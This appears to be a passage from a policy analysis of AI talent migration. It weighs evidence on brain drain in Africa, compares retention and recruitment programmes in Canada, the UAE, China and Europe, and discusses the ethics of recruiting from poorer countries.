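Harm seems most likely in Africa, but it is also hardest to prove there. Batista and colleagues report that a third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated, as have 91 percent of people born in Ethiopia who hold a doctorate. If Ethiopia had trained all of those people itself, it would have needed to train eleven times as many as it would have without emigration to end up with the same number at home. But many probably earned their doctorates abroad and might never have had the chance at home, so the 91 percent figure greatly overstates the country's loss.

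*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) describes a "profound" brain drain and concludes that relatively few professors who specialise in AI remain on the continent. It cites two other publications for the brain drain, but gives no figures for emigrants or for past or current professors. Its explanation, that people leave for better research facilities, stable funding and higher pay, is plausible but rests on assertion.

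The shortage itself is better documented. African researchers produce under 5 percent of the world's AI research, and fewer than a quarter of African students take degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In a survey by the software company SAP, 90 percent of African organisations said a lack of AI expertise was already hurting their business. But a shortage can come from training too few people as well as from losing them. A country that trained 20 AI researchers and lost five has 15 left, as does one that trained 150 and lost 135. The first country mostly needs more university places, while the second has a serious emigration problem.

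Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, also write that emigration weakens local AI capacity. Their evidence is an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42 percent of top AI researchers move abroad. That figure is worldwide and based on authors at a leading conference, and they point out that most developing countries are underrepresented at such conferences. It is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people leave Lagos or Kampala. Okolo and Raji also list Lagos and Johannesburg among the world's emerging AI hubs, which would be hard to build if every good specialist had left.

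According to Agbeyangi and Lukose, Nigeria has about 57 AI startups, 28 data centres and many universities with postgraduate programmes in AI, but it needs to strengthen undergraduate teaching. Most African AI startups add existing models to their products instead of building their own. These figures suggest that Nigeria's engineers have somewhere to work, which is one of the conditions for a brain gain. To find out whether the country is losing on balance, an official would also need to know how many people graduate each year, how many of them are abroad five years later, and how many chose to study AI because they hoped to leave.

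Evidence from African medicine suggests that departures do not necessarily harm the home country. A study of 53 African countries found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home, and it found no sign that emigration worsened infant mortality. When the Nigerian government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities, infant deaths there fell substantially. Batista and colleagues conclude that the main problem in those places was getting doctors to work outside the cities. The parallel for AI would be specialists who stay in the country but work for banks in the capital, leaving universities without teachers. Stopping emigration would not return those specialists to teaching.

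The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 is non-binding guidance that sets out what governments hope to build. Okolo and Raji list stronger infrastructure, skills and research among its five aims, and unemployment and unequal access to AI among its risks. Training more specialists would help a country with too few graduates, but if most of those specialists leave, African taxpayers could end up training staff for foreign laboratories.

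Harm is most likely in small African countries with high emigration and few professors, because they resemble the countries that lost out in Beine and colleagues' simulations. The evidence is inconclusive for Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa, which have most of the continent's AI companies. Batista and colleagues say economists most need new research on poorer and more fragile countries, since most good studies cover large middle-income countries such as India and the Philippines.

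### Tests for a harmful departure

No single number can show whether departures harm the home country, so an official has to combine several pieces of evidence, most of which a ministry could collect itself.

| What to check | Points to harm | Points to little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graduates | Grows by less than 1 ÷ (1 − p) requires | Grows by more, and graduates find skilled jobs |
| Vacant posts | Professors' posts stay empty and courses close | Equally good people fill them within a year or so |
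| Remaining colleagues | Publish or patent less than similar groups that lost nobody | Carry on as before |
| Work before leaving | Leavers taught, led teams or ran companies | Leavers had long been unable to use their skills |
| Contact afterwards | Joint papers and visits stop | Emigrants return, invest or work with former colleagues |
| Who paid | The state paid for the degree and receives little tax | The family paid, or the emigrant trained abroad |

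The growth in graduates counts as a brain gain only if the chance to leave caused it. A new university or the popularity of AI would also raise enrolment. Asking students helps identify the cause. In a survey of top school-leavers from Tonga and Papua New Guinea, the economists John Gibson and David McKenzie found that about 85 percent had thought about emigrating while at school, and that many had taken extra classes because of this. A ministry could ask its own AI students the same questions. It could also compare courses that have many alumni abroad with courses that have few, as Khanna and Morales did.

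Suppose a country used to train 100 AI specialists a year, none of whom left. Foreign companies start to recruit there, enrolment rises as a result, and the country now trains 150 a year, of whom 60 leave. It keeps 90, ten fewer than before. If 15 emigrants also return each year with experience, it gains 105, slightly more than it used to. But if the 60 include three of the country's eight AI professors, the number of graduates will start to fall within a few years, and the country will end up worse off even though this year's figures look good. Vacant teaching posts are worth checking first because they give the earliest warning.

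## Choosing policies to keep, attract or bring back specialists

Once a government knows why its AI specialists leave, it can choose a policy that addresses that reason. Some of the money will still go to people who would have stayed or come anyway, and whether the policy is worth its cost depends largely on how many such people there are.

### Matching the policy to the cause

| Policy | Cause it addresses | How it often fails |
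|---|---|---|
| Research chairs and institutes | Colleagues, research funding | Chairs go to people who had no plan to leave, or funding stops after one term |
| Computing power | Lack of computing power | The machine arrives late |
| Tax relief | Pay | Most of it goes to people who would have come anyway |
| Visas | Entry rules | They let people in but give them no reason to come |
| Scholarships tied to return | Few funded study places at home | Graduates find no suitable job at home |
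| Paid return | Pay, research funding | The strongest candidates refuse |
| Work with those abroad | Loss of colleagues and supervisors | Contact ends when the organiser moves on |

None of these policies does much for graduates who leave because companies have stopped hiring juniors. To keep them, a government would have to subsidise first jobs.

A policy's cost per person is the spending divided by the number of specialists who are in the country only because of the policy. Suppose 1,000 foreign specialists a year each receive tax relief worth €15,000, and 900 of them would have come without it. The government gives up €13.5 million in tax from those 900 to attract the other 100, or €135,000 per extra arrival in the first year. The extra arrivals also pay some tax, which lowers the cost. The cost rises if neighbouring countries introduce the same relief.

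Visas cost far less because applicants' fees can cover much of the administration. They work best where people already want to come but the rules stop them. Visas are more valuable if they cover spouses and lead to permanent residence.

The cost per person is hardest to work out for computing power, because a public machine has many users. If a $40 million machine keeps 20 researchers in the country, it costs $2 million for each of them, but hundreds of others will use it too. Officials should therefore judge it mainly on the research it makes possible. They also have to deliver it on time, because a machine that opens two years late may already be out of date.

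With a scholarship tied to return, the government pays for study abroad and the student promises to work at home afterwards. Kazakhstan's Bolashak programme, for example, has long required graduates to work in the country for several years, with family property as security. Suppose 100 scholarships cost $100,000 each and 70 graduates return, of whom 50 would have returned anyway. The government has then spent $500,000 for each of the 20 people who returned because of the scheme. Penalties for staying abroad are often weak, because a foreign employer can pay them. Strict enforcement can do harm if it forces someone with a doctorate in AI into a job that doesn't use it.

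Governments can also pay emigrants to teach or supervise without moving back. A six-week visit might cost $10,000, so ten visits a year would cost about as much as one well-paid post. The visits do not increase the number of specialists in the country, but they can keep a doctoral programme open. They often depend on one enthusiastic professor, and some universities do not let outsiders supervise students.

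The four programmes below have been measured very unevenly.

| Programme | Published spending | Measured result | Comparison available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's chairs | C$86.5 million planned in the first phase | 105 chairs by 2021, 143 by 2026 | Chairs' own answers in surveys |
| UAE's visas and university | No separate figure for recruitment | Net gain of about 31 AI authors and inventors in 2025 | Neighbouring Saudi Arabia |
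| China's Young Thousand Talents | Not part of the evaluation | Returners published 27% more than similar scientists abroad | Matched scientists, for output only |
| "Choose Europe" | €500 million for 2025–27 | None yet | None yet |

### Canada's chairs and institutes

Canada gives professors at its three AI institutes five-year chairs, which pay for students and top up salaries. In its evaluation of the first phase, the federal industry ministry, ISED (2022), found that 105 people held chairs in March 2021, of whom the institutes had recruited 55 and retained 50. The C$86.5 million set aside for chairs comes to about C$165,000 a year for each person over five years. At the one institute whose accounts ISED examined, 42 percent of the money went to graduate students and 40 percent to the professor's salary. If that was typical, a chair added about C$66,000 a year to a professor's pay, far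 less than a large AI company can offer.

Chairs seem to value other things at least as much as pay. In the survey for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 85 percent named the freedom to recruit researchers and students as a benefit, and 79 percent named contact with the institutes. This fits the programme's design, which focuses more on colleagues and research funding than on pay.

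In the earlier survey, 39 of 52 chairs said they had considered a similar post abroad. If all 39 would otherwise have worked abroad, and the 52 were typical of all chairs, the programme paid about C$1.1 million for each person it kept or attracted. The real figure is probably higher, because many people who consider a foreign job never take one.

| Share of chairs who would otherwise have worked abroad | Cost per person kept or attracted |
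|---|---|
| 75% | C$1.1 million |
| 25% | C$3.3 million |
| 10% | C$8.2 million |

ISED acknowledged in 2022 that many of its interviewees ran the programme or benefited from it, and that other funders made the programme's effect hard to isolate. Since the institutes nominate candidates and CIFAR approves them, a stronger test would be to compare how many approved and rejected nominees left Canada, provided CIFAR has rejected enough nominees.

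Canada's national figures look poor beside these results. Stanford HAI's data imply a net loss of about 85 AI authors and inventors in 2025, after a strong inflow around 2020. According to ISED, Canada's share of the world's top 0.5 percent of AI researchers fell from 10 percent in 2019 to 3 percent in 2022, which the ministry attributes to faster growth elsewhere. The chairs programme is too small to reverse the outflow by itself, as the number of chairs grew by only eight a year between 2021–22 and 2023–24. BCG reports that Canada also fell from the top three destinations to seventh for highly skilled people in all fields. This suggests a cause outside AI, and Canada's lower immigration targets since 2024 are an obvious candidate.

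ISED's 2022 evaluation cites a consultancy's finding that Canada rose 20 places between 2015 and 2019 in a ranking of net migration of people with AI skills. CIFAR named the first chairs only in 2018, so much of that rise probably had other causes.

The chairs' students may affect Canada's net flow more than the chairs themselves do. In 2023–24, 310 graduate students supervised by chairs finished their degrees, against a target of 160. If just over a quarter of them left Canada, their departures would equal the country's entire net loss for 2025. ISED counts these graduates but does not report where they went to work, and that would be the most useful figure to add to the next evaluation.

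The government was less successful at providing computing power. It budgeted C$40 million for a project to give AI researchers more capacity, but most of the project's steps ran one to two years late. According to ISED, the delays came from procurement, scarce equipment and slow agreement on how to share the machines among the institutes.

Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, reports that CIFAR spent its last C$24 million on 42 new or renewed chairs, an average of about C$571,000 each. The renewed chairs include three professors who once led Google DeepMind's now-closed laboratory in Edmonton. The programme probably made it easier for them to stay, but they might have stayed anyway. The new chairs include two researchers recruited from New York University.

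The 2026 strategy raises the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. If each new chair costs as much as one in the latest batch, 57 more would cost about C$33 million over five years.

### The UAE's visas and AI university

The United Arab Emirates offers skilled foreigners long-term "golden visas", which do not depend on an employer, and charges no income tax on salaries. In 2019 it also founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Together, these policies address pay, entry rules and colleagues.

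The country is doing well by the available measures, with one of the world's highest net gains of AI talent relative to its LinkedIn membership. The National links this gain to heavy spending on infrastructure, education and research, but does not show that any one policy caused it. Calculating a cost per specialist would require the university's budget and the number of its graduates who stay, which the evidence does not include.

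By the same conversion as in the earlier table of flows, Stanford HAI's data imply that Saudi Arabia had a net gain of 37 AI authors and inventors in 2025, on a stock of 3,430. That is about 1 percent, the same rate as in the UAE, even without the Abu Dhabi university. This suggests that untaxed pay and heavy state investment, which the two countries share, explain more of the gain than anything particular to the Emirates. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Saudi Arabia has its own research university, KAUST, and its own residence scheme.

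The gain is not limited to AI either. BCG estimates that the UAE attracted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers of all kinds in 2025. A researcher could check whether the number of AI specialists grew faster than the number of accountants, for example, who benefit from the same tax regime but not from the university.

The UAE's gains may not last, because foreigners rarely become citizens and people who come for untaxed pay can leave if a neighbouring country offers more.

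### China's programmes to bring scientists home

The Chinese government launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 and a version for younger scientists, Young Thousand Talents, in 2011. Physics World describes Young Thousand Talents as offering generous income subsidies and start-up grants. Of the four programmes, Young Thousand Talents has the best published evaluation, although it covers science and engineering in general.

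*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) examines the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, and compares 399 scientists who accepted the offer with 73 who refused. Stanford SCCEI, a centre on China's economy, gives the main figures in its summary, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

| Before the offer | Accepted | Refused |
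|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The programme thus mostly attracted good scientists who did not yet have their own laboratory. Shi and colleagues matched each returner with a scientist of similar education and early output who had stayed abroad. The returners went on to publish 27 percent more papers than their matches, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the place that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 after the researchers allowed for funding and team size, so money and staff explain much of that gain.

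This comparison estimates how returning affected the scientists' output, not how many returned because of the programme. Most of those who accepted had no faculty post abroad, and some would have taken a job in China anyway. Following applicants who narrowly missed the award would help to show how many scientists the programme brought back.

Returns to China were also rising for other reasons. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 working paper that tracked authors in elite journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences. It counted 31 returners in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, whether or not a programme had recruited them. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes the trend to more hostile American policy and larger Chinese research budgets.

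The working paper also found benefits for scientists who had never left. After their first paper with a returner, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by 8 percent in the same year and by about 15 percent three years later. At a typical institution, one additional returner was associated with a 17 percent gain among colleagues who had never worked with one. It seems unlikely that returners would help these colleagues more than their own co-authors, so part of the 17 percent may arise because improving institutions attract more returners.

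The evidence that specialists return home is weaker for AI. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations and had papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had gone back to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. This fits the earlier finding that China's share of elite AI researchers has grown mainly through training and jobs at home.

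Few foreigners come either, although China has introduced large grants and a visa for scientists over the past two years. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, one person had made the opposite journey. This ratio covers whole careers, so most of the moves it counts happened before the visa existed. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that the effects of recent American restrictions may not yet appear in the data either. The ratio shows how far China has to go, but it is weak evidence of whether the new visa works.

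### Europe's "Choose Europe" offers

The European Commission launched "Choose Europe for Science" in May 2025, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027. It offers longer and larger grants to researchers in all fields. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland add tax breaks and language courses for foreigners in important industries, according to Pal and colleagues.

If the average grant were €1.5 million, which is only a guess, €500 million would pay for about 330 researchers. If half of them would have moved to Europe anyway, each additional researcher would cost €3 million.

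Nobody has measured the results, and the early signs conflict. Pal and colleagues found that, for the first time in years, more AI specialists were moving from the United States to Europe than in the opposite direction. But their data end in September 2025, four months after the launch, and few researchers can move a laboratory that quickly, so American cuts and visa rules are a more likely cause. The balance can also shift when fewer Europeans leave.

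France issued only 1.4 percent more visas in its "skills and talent" category, which includes scientists, in 2025 than in 2024. BCG nevertheless reports that France gained ground in every category of skilled worker that year, which is possible because the number of people moving between countries fell by 11.6 percent worldwide. A country whose arrivals fell by 5 percent would still have increased its share of the total.

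The European Commission could produce better evidence than Canada's at little cost. Panels rank applicants for research grants, so it could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. If 40 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second moved to Europe, the grant would account for only 15 of the first group's 40 percentage points.

### When governments bid against one another

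The Canadian government writes in its 2026 strategy that every major economy is trying to attract the same researchers. Each government's offer may look sensible on its own, but together the offers may leave all of them worse off. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate.

Two countries, A and B, can each offer a package that costs 30. It attracts specialists worth 50 from the other country if that country offers nothing, and attracts nobody if both offer one.

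| | B offers nothing | B offers a package |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers nothing** | A 0, B 0 | A −50, B +20 |
| **A offers a package** | A +20, B −50 | A −30, B −30 |

If B offers nothing, A gains 20 by bidding and 0 by not bidding. If B bids, A loses 30 by bidding and 50 by not bidding. A therefore does better by bidding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both countries bid and spend 30 each, but nobody moves. The specialists benefit, since much of the money reaches them as pay or equipment.

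Similarly, *China in Transition*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, describes local governments in China rushing to add their own schemes to the national one, including Shenzhen's Peacock Plan. A scientist who chooses Shenzhen over Shanghai doesn't increase the number of scientists in China.

Three changes to the example improve the outcome.

**Training new people.** Suppose A instead spends its 30 on training specialists worth 50. A ends up with +20 if B also trains and −30 if B bids, the same results it would get by bidding. But B is better off by 50 in both cases when A trains. If training produces specialists worth even slightly more than 50, both governments should prefer it to bidding.

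**Drawing people from the dominant countries.** If each package attracts specialists worth 50 from the United States, both countries gain 20 and the loss falls on the United States, which can absorb it more easily. But American companies can raise their own offers, so this works best with people who want to leave for reasons other than pay.

**Sharing facilities.** Suppose two countries each pay 15 towards a joint laboratory, and it keeps in each country specialists worth 25 who would otherwise have gone to the United States. Each country gains a net 10. The two governments would also have to agree not to bid for each other's staff, because each would still be tempted to.

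Bidding is also less attractive for a country that loses little when specialists leave. If the departing specialists were worth only 25 to B, perhaps because they had no equipment there, B would do better to let them go than to spend 30 to keep them.

### What poorer countries can do without matching salaries

Most governments cannot match what foreign AI companies pay, but the Chinese evaluation suggests that they can still attract some people. Those who accepted offers were mostly younger scientists working in other people's laboratories, and the biggest change after they returned was that they led their own. A university in Accra or Hanoi could offer a talented postdoctoral researcher a small group, two funded students and freedom from heavy teaching. This would cost more than offering only a title, but far less than an American salary.

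A government with very little money could concentrate on the few people who train others. Paying each of the eight professors in the earlier example an extra $20,000 a year would cost $160,000 a year. If this kept one professor who would otherwise have left, the country would also keep that professor's future graduates. Such a supplement can cause resentment in other departments, which is a reason to tie it to the number of students who graduate.

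Governments can also create jobs at home by attracting foreign employers. Bengaluru has more than 880 centres where multinational companies do software and other technical work, according to Pal and colleagues, and companies come partly because Indian salaries are low. BCG ranks India among the top three destinations for AI specialists but suspects that most arrivals are Indians coming home, who need somewhere to work. The same companies may also hire university teachers, so a government could ask each company to fund doctoral places or lend staff to teach.

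Neighbouring countries can also pool resources. Five countries with two AI professors each could run one doctoral programme with ten supervisors and a shared computer, which none could sustain alone. The practical problems are who hosts it, whether students can get visas, and whether each university will recognise the others' degrees.

Much of this depends on training enough people. In Finland, a high-income country, the home-educated share of AI professionals rose from 50.2 to 59.1 percent between April 2024 and September 2025, which Pal and colleagues connect with its investment in AI education. The share could also have risen because foreigners left, but this is less likely because Stanford HAI's data imply a net loss of only about 13 AI authors and inventors in 2025.

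### Whether rich countries should recruit from poorer ones

A rich country that hires a Ghanaian AI professor benefits from an education that Ghanaian taxpayers may have paid for. Critics consider this unfair because the richer country could have trained its own people, while the students left behind may have no one else to supervise them. The objection is weaker if the professor trained abroad at someone else's expense, or if Ghana can easily fill the post.

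The main objection to restricting emigration is that Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state that withholds an engineer's passport makes one person bear the burden of a problem that belongs to the whole country, including its government's failure to fund research. Emigrants also gain a great deal from moving, so foreign employers who refuse to hire them out of fairness to their poorer home country would hurt people from that country.

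Philosophers disagree about how far the right to leave a country extends. In a book-length debate on brain drain, Michael Blake argues that states may not stop skilled citizens from leaving, while Gillian Brock thinks a poor country may require a limited period of service if students know the terms before they enrol. Even on Brock's view, a government could not impose the requirement on people who have already graduated.

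The right to leave is a stronger argument against exit bans than against criticism of recruiters. It requires Ghana to let a professor leave, but it does not require Canada to send someone to Accra to recruit her. The World Health Organization made a similar distinction for doctors and nurses in its 2010 code on international recruitment, which discourages countries from actively recruiting in places with critical shortages but leaves health workers free to apply. The code is voluntary, and critics worry that employers may reject good applicants because of where they come from. A similar code for AI could cover only university teachers, whose departure does the most damage.

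Compensating the countries that specialists leave would avoid that problem, because specialists could still choose where to work. In the 1970s, Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing skilled emigrants' earnings for the benefit of poorer countries. A simpler version would have the recruiting institution pay. Ten percent of the funding for a first-phase Canadian chair is about C$82,000, which would fund nearly two three-year doctorates in Ghana at an assumed C$15,000 a year. If too few supervisors were left in Ghana, the professor who moved could supervise the students remotely from Canada.
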